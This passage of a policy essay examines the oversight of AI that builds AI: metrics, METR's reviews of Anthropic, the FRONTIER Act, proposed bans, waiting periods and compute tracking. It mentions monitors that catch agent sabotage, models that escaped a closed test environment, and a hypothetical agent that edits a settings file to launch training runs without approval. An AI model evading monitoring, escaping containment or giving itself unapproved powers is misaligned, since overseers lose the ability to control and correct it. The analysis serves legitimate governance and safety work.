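| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Real research is messier than tests, and good models soon reach the top score |
| Staff surveys | Where AI helps, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | People misjudge how much a tool helps them |
| Share of staged sabotage caught | Whether monitoring works | The model follows an instruction to misbehave, so the result doesn't show what it would do unprompted |
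| Real attempts to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | The company can count only the attempts it notices |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | The figure doesn't show whether people or AI made the improvements |
| Division of computing between activities | Whether agents are taking over more of the work | Companies would have to classify their computing in the same way |

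Chan and colleagues recommend considering the measures together. A reviewer should be more concerned if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and people also find more defects in its work than if only one of these happens. They also suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. Its monitor blocked one in 47,000 of them, which works out to roughly 21,000. A second system read the records afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing used for AI R&D went to safety work, which Anthropic considers a conservative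 estimate. No standard method exists for producing any of these figures, so an outsider can't compare them with another company's. They also leave out how many harmful actions the monitor missed, which an IVO would most need to know.

Clymer and colleagues set two deadlines for the precautions a laboratory should have. The first comes when agents do most of a laboratory's research and engineering, meaning that the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the laboratory's staff should thoroughly understand how it trains its models and tests their safety, and the laboratory should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power.

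The second point comes when AI could improve itself, or other AI, to a catastrophic level within about a year, with very little human help and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. By then, a developer should quickly tell its government about new catastrophic risks and be able to protect its software from the best-resourced thieves, its own staff and its own models. Clymer and colleagues offer these points as aids to communication, not as legal triggers.

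A reviewer could check some of this directly. To see whether engineers understand the training, the reviewer could ask them to explain, without an AI agent's help, where a model's training data came from and how a safety experiment worked. To test whether the company can detect unapproved training runs, the reviewer could arrange one and time how long the company took to notice. Security against a foreign intelligence service is much harder to test, because the reviewer can't imitate the attacker.

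Clymer and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust the AI, but Ball expects that reviewers could not keep up without using AI extensively. Both positions are reasonable, and together they suggest that an IVO should at least avoid using a laboratory's own models to review that laboratory.

### How the reviews of 2026 went

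METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of how such reviews work. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not adequately supported its argument about the danger from automated R&D. This was partly because the argument relied on staff surveys, although METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR wrote a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so a review with no legal force could influence a company that was willing to listen.

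The August report showed why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had calculated 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

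METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high. But readers of the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to Anthropic's threshold, and METR could point out the difference only because Anthropic had shown it both versions.

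The terms of these reviews improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, relied only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the longer assessment of Anthropic's speed-up, METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

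On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff got company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement is separate from the assessment of the speed-up, which began earlier.

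Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the evaluators but concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made a similar commitment, had given them the full access of an employee. He attributes this mainly to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can read the risk team's files but not the details of a new training method may struggle to judge how soon the next model will arrive or what it will be able to do.

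Inside access is still useful. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) records that a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for weeks found gaps in the software the company uses to monitor its agents.

METR is in some respects more independent than an IVO would be. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free access to their models. An IVO would be chosen and paid by the developer it reviews. But METR needs Anthropic's consent, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a very large developer could not refuse its reviewer.

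### Whether an audit can bind an unwilling company

Ball bases his case for private reviewers on how well financial auditing works. Investors trust Walmart's accounts because an outside firm checks them against standards that a private body writes under the supervision of a federal regulator. Ball estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue, or under $10 million a year for a company with $10 billion in revenue. He thinks private bodies would do the reviews better than a government agency, because governments struggle to recruit experts and buy technology.

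The scheme might not need a law. An insurer could agree to cover some of a laboratory's legal liability only if the laboratory passed a review. The insurer would lose money if the review was careless, so it would have a reason to choose a strict reviewer. However, this incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because no insurer could pay for them.

Ball names several ways the idea could fail. Reviews might cost so much that new companies could not enter the field. Reviewers might become too close to the industry, or lobby with it for rules that keep competitors out. The process might become a formality. Ball discloses that he advises organisations that promote this kind of verification and owns a small stake in a company that works on AI insurance.

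Mowshowitz doubts that reviews can restrain an unwilling company. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not easily game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could game one too. As evidence, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He sees the same weakness in testing before release, because the major laboratories already do it and nothing forces them to act on the results.

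Mowshowitz's own experience partly counts against his doubt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he admits that he was sceptical of Anthropic's reports at first, then found that the company had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. But this shows what a willing company does, and his doubt is about less willing ones. Despite his doubt, he supports independent audits, and he considers embedded evaluators a partial answer to who should conduct them.

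King's more direct reply is that an IVO that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence, and that IVOs would want a reputation for competence because they would compete for clients. The threat of losing the licence is the stronger incentive. Competition might improve standards, but a developer that wanted an easy review would look for the most lenient IVO, and other IVOs might relax their standards to keep clients. The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would have little to fear apart from losing its licence.

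The Under Secretary would therefore have to notice lenient reviewers before a disaster exposed them. One way, which the bill allows, would be to order a second assessment of the same laboratory and compare the two. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which could supply shared test methods. These would make it easier to spot an IVO that passed a model other IVOs would fail.

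An unwilling company could comply with the FRONTIER Act in form only, by hiring an IVO, filing every report on time and promising corrections that it then made slowly. But it could not legally keep the IVO from its records, and the government would receive the IVO's findings at the same time as the company. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for this, so the FRONTIER Act would be an improvement even if the fines for a bad report turned out to be weak.

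## Bans and waiting periods for AI that builds AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large laboratory could go on using AI to build AI while its reviewer worked, unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent danger. Two proposals from September 2026 would make the laboratory stop until a new federal agency agreed to let it resume. In November Dario Amodei suggested a milder rule that would let the research continue but require a waiting period before each new model could be used in it.

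### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 September. Its central rule would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". The official summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

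The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed people "across most domains", a higher threshold than the summary's. A model that equalled a competent professional in law, programming and medicine might meet the summary's definition but not the press release's. The sponsors have published the bill text, and its wording would decide this in court, but an engineer who risks prison needs to know the answer before training starts.

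The second part of the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, a company would submit a plan before developing an advanced model and need final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

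The pause has no end date. Federal rulemaking can take up to eight months, not counting drafting, and Congress would first have to fund a department and the Senate confirm its head, so a year would be quick. The president could prolong the pause by leaving the top post empty, or shorten it by appointing someone to write weak rules quickly. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

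The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. In the press release, Casar adds the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which bears most directly on automated AI R&D.

Some of these abilities are already common. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, and a coding agent that installs a new tool for itself has, in a sense, modified its own functions. Read literally, the list would cover products that millions of people used in 2026, so its scope would depend largely on how narrowly the department interpreted it.

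Certain decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they break the law recklessly. The summary compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose the right to operate (the "corporate death penalty"), and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the government could seize the assets and intellectual property involved.

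The threat of prison helps where liability is weak, because a company can't lose more than it owns. But a penalty based on what a model can do may discourage people from testing for it. A manager who orders a thorough test and learns that the model can redesign itself is then in charge of an illegal system, while one who never orders the test can plead ignorance. A court might call that ignorance reckless, but a duty to test, with protection for anyone who promptly reports the result, would remove the problem.

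The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee. Current employees of AI companies signed statements supporting it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The same article describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

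Sanders and Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which they did. The bill will still lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it and then get either Trump's signature or the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override his veto. The British parliament has a similar bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

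### The Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill aimed more directly at AI that builds AI. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban on a given activity would end once federal guardrails existed and a new agency had approved that activity. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) is based on a summary that Khanna had shared with CNBC, and the bill's text was not public when the article appeared on 29 September.

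The agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. It would also set standards for closed test environments and kill switches. Khanna said he based the bill on conversations with safety groups, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

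Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to staff who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. These acts leave evidence that a prosecutor can show to a jury, whereas experts could disagree in good faith about whether a model matches people across a broad range of tasks. Stan's summary applies "knowingly" only to deployment, so it is unclear whether engineers would face charges for switching off logging for an hour to repair it, as they sometimes do.

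| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Superintelligence; "precursor" abilities; for a time, developing the most advanced AI | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls |
| Until when | Permanently for superintelligence; for the pause, until the new department has rules and a review process | Until federal guardrails exist and the agency approves the activity |
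| Who may lift it | Congress for the ban; the new department for the pause | The new agency |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate; loss of assets | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |
| Text | Public | Only a summary by 29 September |

### How the bans would apply in a laboratory

In the earlier example, a laboratory's agents work overnight to choose training settings for its next model. If a researcher looks over their choice in the morning and accepts it, the question under the Sanders and Casar bill would be whether AI is developing new AI "instead of humans". The laboratory would argue that the agents work alongside a human. The department might reply that a person who glances at a finished result has not developed anything.

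Khanna's ban leads to a similar argument over the words "recursively self-improve". Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so the overnight run would be legal under it. OpenAI's definition covers AI speeding up the development of future AI, so the run would be illegal, along with much of the company's ordinary work.

Khanna's containment rule would clearly forbid one of the agents from editing a settings file so that it could start training runs without approval. An inspector could prove the violation by comparing the file with the previous day's copy. The rule would also have covered the models that escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment in July 2026. It is the easiest rule in the two proposals to enforce and the least likely to catch harmless research.

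Both proposals focus on advanced models, so they seem unlikely to affect the hospital that uses AutoML or the university that searches for image-recognition networks. This makes them better targeted than ControlAI's flat prohibition on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. But a pause would stop far more than the overnight run, because a laboratory could not train a larger model even if people wrote every line of the code. It would restrict automated research and the slower human research that it replaced equally.

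### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants laws for companies at or near the frontier that would slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up.

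Parekh (2026) summarises the essay's five principles in *AI*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers would have the power to block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, much as bank supervisors do in banks. A "speed limit" would impose a waiting period on AI that improves AI. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their capabilities.

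Under the speed limit, a company with a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones may not use it to improve its next model for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work.

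According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day delay over time. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop the rule without breaking a promise.

### How many generations fit in a year

Suppose each new model builds the next one. Each generation takes the waiting period *w* plus the time *t* that the model needs to build its successor after the wait, both in days, so there can be 365/(*w* + *t*) generations a year. Even if *t* fell almost to zero, there could be no more than 365/*w* a year, which is 26 generations for a 14-day wait, six for 60 days and four for 90 days.

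| Time needed to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 a year | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The top row is close to the pace of 2026, when OpenAI released two models two months apart. A 14-day wait would make only a modest difference at that pace. The bottom row describes the intelligence explosion that Good imagined, where a 60-day wait would cut 365 generations a year to six. The rule therefore has the largest effect in the scenario that people fear most, and regulators don't need to know in advance whether that scenario will happen. This is its main advantage over a capability threshold, which depends on measuring what a system can do.

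A cap of 26 generations a year is a weak limit, though. If each generation were only 10% better than the last, 26 of them would multiply the starting ability by almost 12. Six generations would improve it by 77%, and four by 46%.

The cap also limits only the length of the chain, so a company could train any number of models in a year as long as none of them helped build another too early.

### What the old model does during the wait

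The table leaves out any work done on the successor while the new model waits. In practice, the researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the laboratory could finish the successor in 90 days with the previous model or in 45 days with the new one. Without a rule, it uses the new model and finishes in 45 days.

During a 14-day wait, the old model does 14/90 of the job, or about 16%. The new model does the remaining 84% in 38 days, so the laboratory finishes in 52 days, seven days later than it would have without the wait. With a 90-day wait, the old model finishes the whole job alone, and the delay is 45 days.

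If the new model works *s* times as fast as the old one, waiting *w* days to use it delays the work by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the old model doesn't finish before the wait ends.

| New model's research speed, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
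| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The waiting period would therefore delay a laboratory very little for an ordinary upgrade, but by nearly its full length for a sudden leap. This is sensible, since people most need time to examine a model after a leap. At the speeds of late 2026, a 14-day rule would add closer to a few days of extra safety than two weeks.

A wait's usefulness also depends on what happens during it. METR's examination of Anthropic's research ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. An equally deep study of a new model would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and a 14-day wait would leave time for little more than standard tests. The hospitals in the earlier example, which replaced their software three months late, would recover only half of the shortfall from a 90-day wait if the new model were twice as fast.

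### Small updates, early copies and labels

A company can also reduce the delay by improving a model through a series of small updates, as laboratories often do. Amodei's proposed trigger is a model that is "significantly" more capable. If the law defined significant as 10% better on an agreed set of tests, ten updates of 3% each would produce a model 34% better than the original without triggering a wait. A legislature could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed a wait, instead of with the version just before it. In this example, the fourth update would then trigger a wait.

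The starting date also matters, because Anthropic counts 14 days from the end of training and a model can be useful before then. Developers usually train in stages, first on a huge body of text and then by trial and reward, and they save copies along the way. If a laboratory used a saved copy to write code for the model's successor while the last stage was still running, it could do weeks of work before the 14 days began. A statute would have to bar such use both before and during the wait.

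The exemption for safety and security work is the hardest part to police. It has a good purpose, which is to let the people who check a new model use their best tool. But it depends on distinguishing safety work from capabilities work, which is as hard here as it was with the crashing training jobs.

An inspector can avoid some of these arguments by checking which accounts used the new model rather than what they used it for. During the wait, only named safety and security staff would be able to use the model, and the access list and logs would show whether anyone else had. A further rule could bar the laboratory from using the model's text and code in its successor until the wait ended. That would also stop the laboratory from training its old model on the new one's answers, which would pass on some of the new model's ability without technically breaking the access rule. The FRONTIER Act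 has a similar clause on models trained on a suspended model's outputs.

No such rule can fully contain an idea. If a safety researcher learns a better training method from the new model, the researcher will still know it when talking to the training team. An embedded evaluator might notice that the team was having suspiciously many good ideas but would struggle to prove where they came from. The rule is likely to work better against thousands of agents running day and night than against a few people talking, and the agents are the larger danger.

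### Anthropic's six-week delay

Alongside the waiting period, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the date from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

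Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff from the teams that improve its models to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh reports that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior leaders. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its own models for much of the searching. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

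The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, modelled how much time the delay gives everyone else in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

There are several reasons to expect a small number. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, with help from its existing models, so its researchers may start the January run with better methods than they would have used in November. Other laboratories have not stopped. The delay also affects only one training run, whereas a waiting period would apply to every generation of models. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but the true figure would have to be at least ten times larger for the delay to gain even a month.

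The changes Anthropic made during the delay may have done more good than the extra time itself. The better protection for its model weights lasts beyond January, and the transfers show that a frontier laboratory can move senior people from capabilities to safety work within weeks. A legislature that wanted to require such a move would now have evidence against a company's claim that it was impossible.

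### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter and conditional limits

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, asked for less than either Amodei or Sanders had. It called for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask the government to start slowing anything down. Anthropic's June report on AI that builds AI had made a similar case for having the option to slow down. The letter came out with more than 1,100 signatures, and the office of Rep. Whitesides later gave the number as more than 1,300, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists.

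The letter led to a modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed by George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, House members from opposite parties. It would direct the government to track AI self-improvement and give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the information it needs to do so. The bill would impose no limits, but it would supply measurements that any later limit would need. At present, the laboratories publish only the measurements they choose.

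The Institute for Progress turned the letter's request into a conditional scheme, in which a company that crossed a threshold would move chips and staff from the risky research to safety work or other uses. The company would keep earning money from the chips, so it would lose less than under a pause and have less reason to resist or cheat.

In the feedback model described earlier, progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a company that moved half of its research effort elsewhere would slow its software progress by only about 29%. To halve its speed, it would have to move three-quarters. If a regulator required a transfer of 20%, for example, progress would slow by about 11%, which would be too small a change for anyone to detect in the test scores.

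Moving resources to other uses can also end up helping the restricted one. If the laboratory uses the spare chips to sell more coding agents, the revenue can pay for more chips next year. If it uses them for safety research, the results may include better training methods. The scheme would work best if the transfers lasted as long as the measurements stayed above the threshold, and if the regulator checked where the chips had gone.

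Amodei's fifth principle would block the next model until its safety and security had caught up, whereas crossing a threshold under the Institute for Progress scheme would trigger a transfer. Blocking the model gives a company a clear reason to invest in safety, because that is how it gets permission to continue. It also requires a measure of whether safety has improved enough, and nobody has one that laboratories and critics both accept.

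The two approaches can work together. A short waiting period could begin immediately, because it needs no measurement of progress beyond the test for a new model. A conditional limit could follow once the monitoring bill, or something like it, had produced figures that a regulator could trust.

### Critics who want more

Sanders thinks slowing down is the wrong remedy. When he introduced the bill, he said that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" instead of easing off the accelerator. In his view, if Amodei is right that the companies may soon be unable to follow what their systems are doing, it is irresponsible to let them make the systems any more advanced.

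The cliff image fits if a single step too far would be fatal and everyone knows roughly where the edge is. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and on that view extra time is valuable even if development continues. His case would be stronger if he explained how he knows that building AI safely is possible, a complaint Zvi Mowshowitz makes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it wasn't possible, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to think the company would notice in time.

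Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say separately whether the United States should pause alone and whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The phrase "infeasible and undesirable" covers both questions at once. If Amodei objects only to pausing alone, the remedy is an agreement with China. If he would oppose even a universal pause, he has to argue from the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety.

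Some people who take superintelligence seriously declined to back the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave Sanders and Casar credit for pushing Congress to act but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". His group would prefer an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. This suggests that the Republican Congress is not the bill's only obstacle.

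### Critics who suspect the companies

Other critics think the companies want the rules for their own benefit. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to the September essay ranging from calling it "a marketing ploy" ahead of Anthropic's share offering to demanding a complete stop. In June, when Anthropic raised the option of slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

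Anthropic did have something to gain, because it listed its shares in November and a reputation for caution may attract customers, staff and investors. But a motive doesn't show that a rule is bad, and this one fits the charge of regulatory capture poorly. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so start-ups would have no new paperwork. A wait would also hurt the leader most, because the company with the best model would have to leave it idle while competitors caught up. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would leave companies' liability for harm unchanged, whereas a company that wanted to write its own rules would probably ask Congress to override state law and shield it from lawsuits.

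The charge of regulatory capture applies better to other parts of the plan. If testers could block internal training, the largest companies would be best placed to afford the testing, influence its standards and hire the people who ran it. Legislators who suspect capture could adopt the waiting period alone, since it doesn't depend on testing.

Giansiracusa also objected that nobody would comply, saying "Elon Musk would never slow down." In September Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, as did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Posting support is easy, however, and by the end of November Anthropic was the only one of these companies to have announced a waiting period. A voluntary wait puts the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage, which is an argument for a law that binds all the frontier companies on the same day.

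### Whether a wait helps China

The most influential objection in Washington is that foreign rivals would not wait. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". According to Parekh, Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how quickly waiting periods would erode a lead. If new models were twice as fast as old ones at research, a 90-day wait would delay each generation by 45 days. A rival that worked just as fast and never waited would close a six-month gap in four generations and a twelve-month gap in eight. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the same rival would need about 26 generations to close a six-month gap. These figures assume that a Chinese laboratory would work just as fast, but it would have fewer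 advanced chips for its experiments, so the real loss is probably smaller.

According to Alberto, the Chinese government called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* accused the United States of trying to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and a monopoly on the rules. Amodei had called for both a slower pace and continued American controls on chip exports. His critics in Washington focused on the slower pace, while Beijing focused on the export controls. If both measures worked as Amodei intends, the controls would hold China back by about as much as the United States slowed down, and the gap between them would stay about the same.

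Supporters of a ban answer that the two countries must negotiate. Sanders compared such talks to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill would make an international ban official American policy. Khanna's proposal also calls for enforceable agreements. But each country would need a way to check whether the other was still training models, and the bills would start the American pause before anyone had shown that this was possible. Casar replies that no other industry gets to set its own level of risk while the world negotiates.

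A short waiting period is easier to defend than a pause of unknown length. If China refused to join, Congress could cut the 60 days to 14 or suspend the rule, and the United States would have lost at most a few weeks per generation of AI systems. A laboratory that had been idle for a year or more and had lost its research staff to other jobs would find it much harder to recover.

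## Oversight through computing power

Laboratories will keep to a pause or waiting period only if someone can check what they do, and countries will agree to one only if they can check each other. Many proposals use computing power, or compute, to enforce limits on AI because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, unlike the ideas that a team of AI agents produces.

### Why chips are easier to watch than software

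The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, gives several reasons for relying on compute, including that officials can measure it, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories in the world make the central component of AI chips. The figure is speculative, but if it is right, officials could track new chips by recording shipments from those factories.

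Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Owners usually announce such sites. Scher acknowledges that small data centres would be much harder to find.

### Reports of training runs

The simplest tool is a duty to report large training runs. A developer can estimate a run's compute from the number of chips and hours, or from the design of the model. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on general-purpose models if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever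 is higher. According to IFP, US federal and state laws require companies to publish very little about how they use their compute.

Reporting each training run separately also fails to capture AutoML searches. Suppose a laboratory's agents train 10,000 small trial models, using 10^22 operations each, to find the best settings for its next model. The search takes 10^26 operations in total, which is the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but each trial takes only one ten-thousandth of that. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one trial would keep 290 chips busy for a day, and the whole search would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. The laboratory then uses the best settings to train the final model with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the threshold.

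### How the rules count discarded trials

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that, under SB 53, a model's total computing power includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The trials are separate models that the laboratory throws away, so on a plain reading their computing power doesn't count, and the final model reaches 5% of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition has much the same effect.

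The EU's count is broader. The Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 artificial training examples in private and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But it may leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method.

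If a researcher studies the 10,000 results and chooses the settings, the search falls under this exemption, and the final model stays at half the EU threshold. If the agents copy the winning settings into the final run by themselves, no human has learnt anything from the search. The general rule might then apply, which would bring the total to ten times the threshold. The Commission's examples do not cover this case.

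| Compute used for | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The final model's main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning before release | Counts | Counts |
| Private artificial training data, including discarded examples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| A trial model whose weights go into the final model | Probably counts | Counts |
| Trials that teach researchers which settings work | Does not count | Does not count |
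| Trials whose results software applies directly | Probably does not count | Unclear |

Even on the strict reading, a laboratory could probably regain the exemption by having one person read a summary of the results. The trial models are also outside the AI Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Open Future (2025) quotes, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

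A legislature could close this gap by adding up all the training compute a developer uses in a year, instead of counting model by model. The search alone would then reach 10^26 operations, while the university that tested 20,000 image-recognition networks would remain far below the threshold. But the regulator would need reliable records of everything a company ran.

### Records from cloud providers

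Cloud companies already keep some of these records for billing, including who rented how many chips and for how long. At the assumed speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, and the total bill is the same however many trials the customer divides the work into.

A laboratory could spread the work over several providers or accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises inspectors to assume that a cloud company's many customers may all be working for one actor. Someone would therefore have to combine different providers' records and check who really owns each account. The records would also not cover laboratories that own their data centres.

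Most existing duties of this kind come from export control. In May 2025 the United States agreed to sell large numbers of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on strict security and reporting terms, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. These measures concern foreign customers, so officials could not use them to find out what an American laboratory was running at home.

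### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can read a data centre's logs, but the operator writes them and could falsify them. Researchers therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake, chiefly the chips' electricity use. Training repeats a cycle that ends with an update to the model's weights, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the electricity use. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, does not update the weights.

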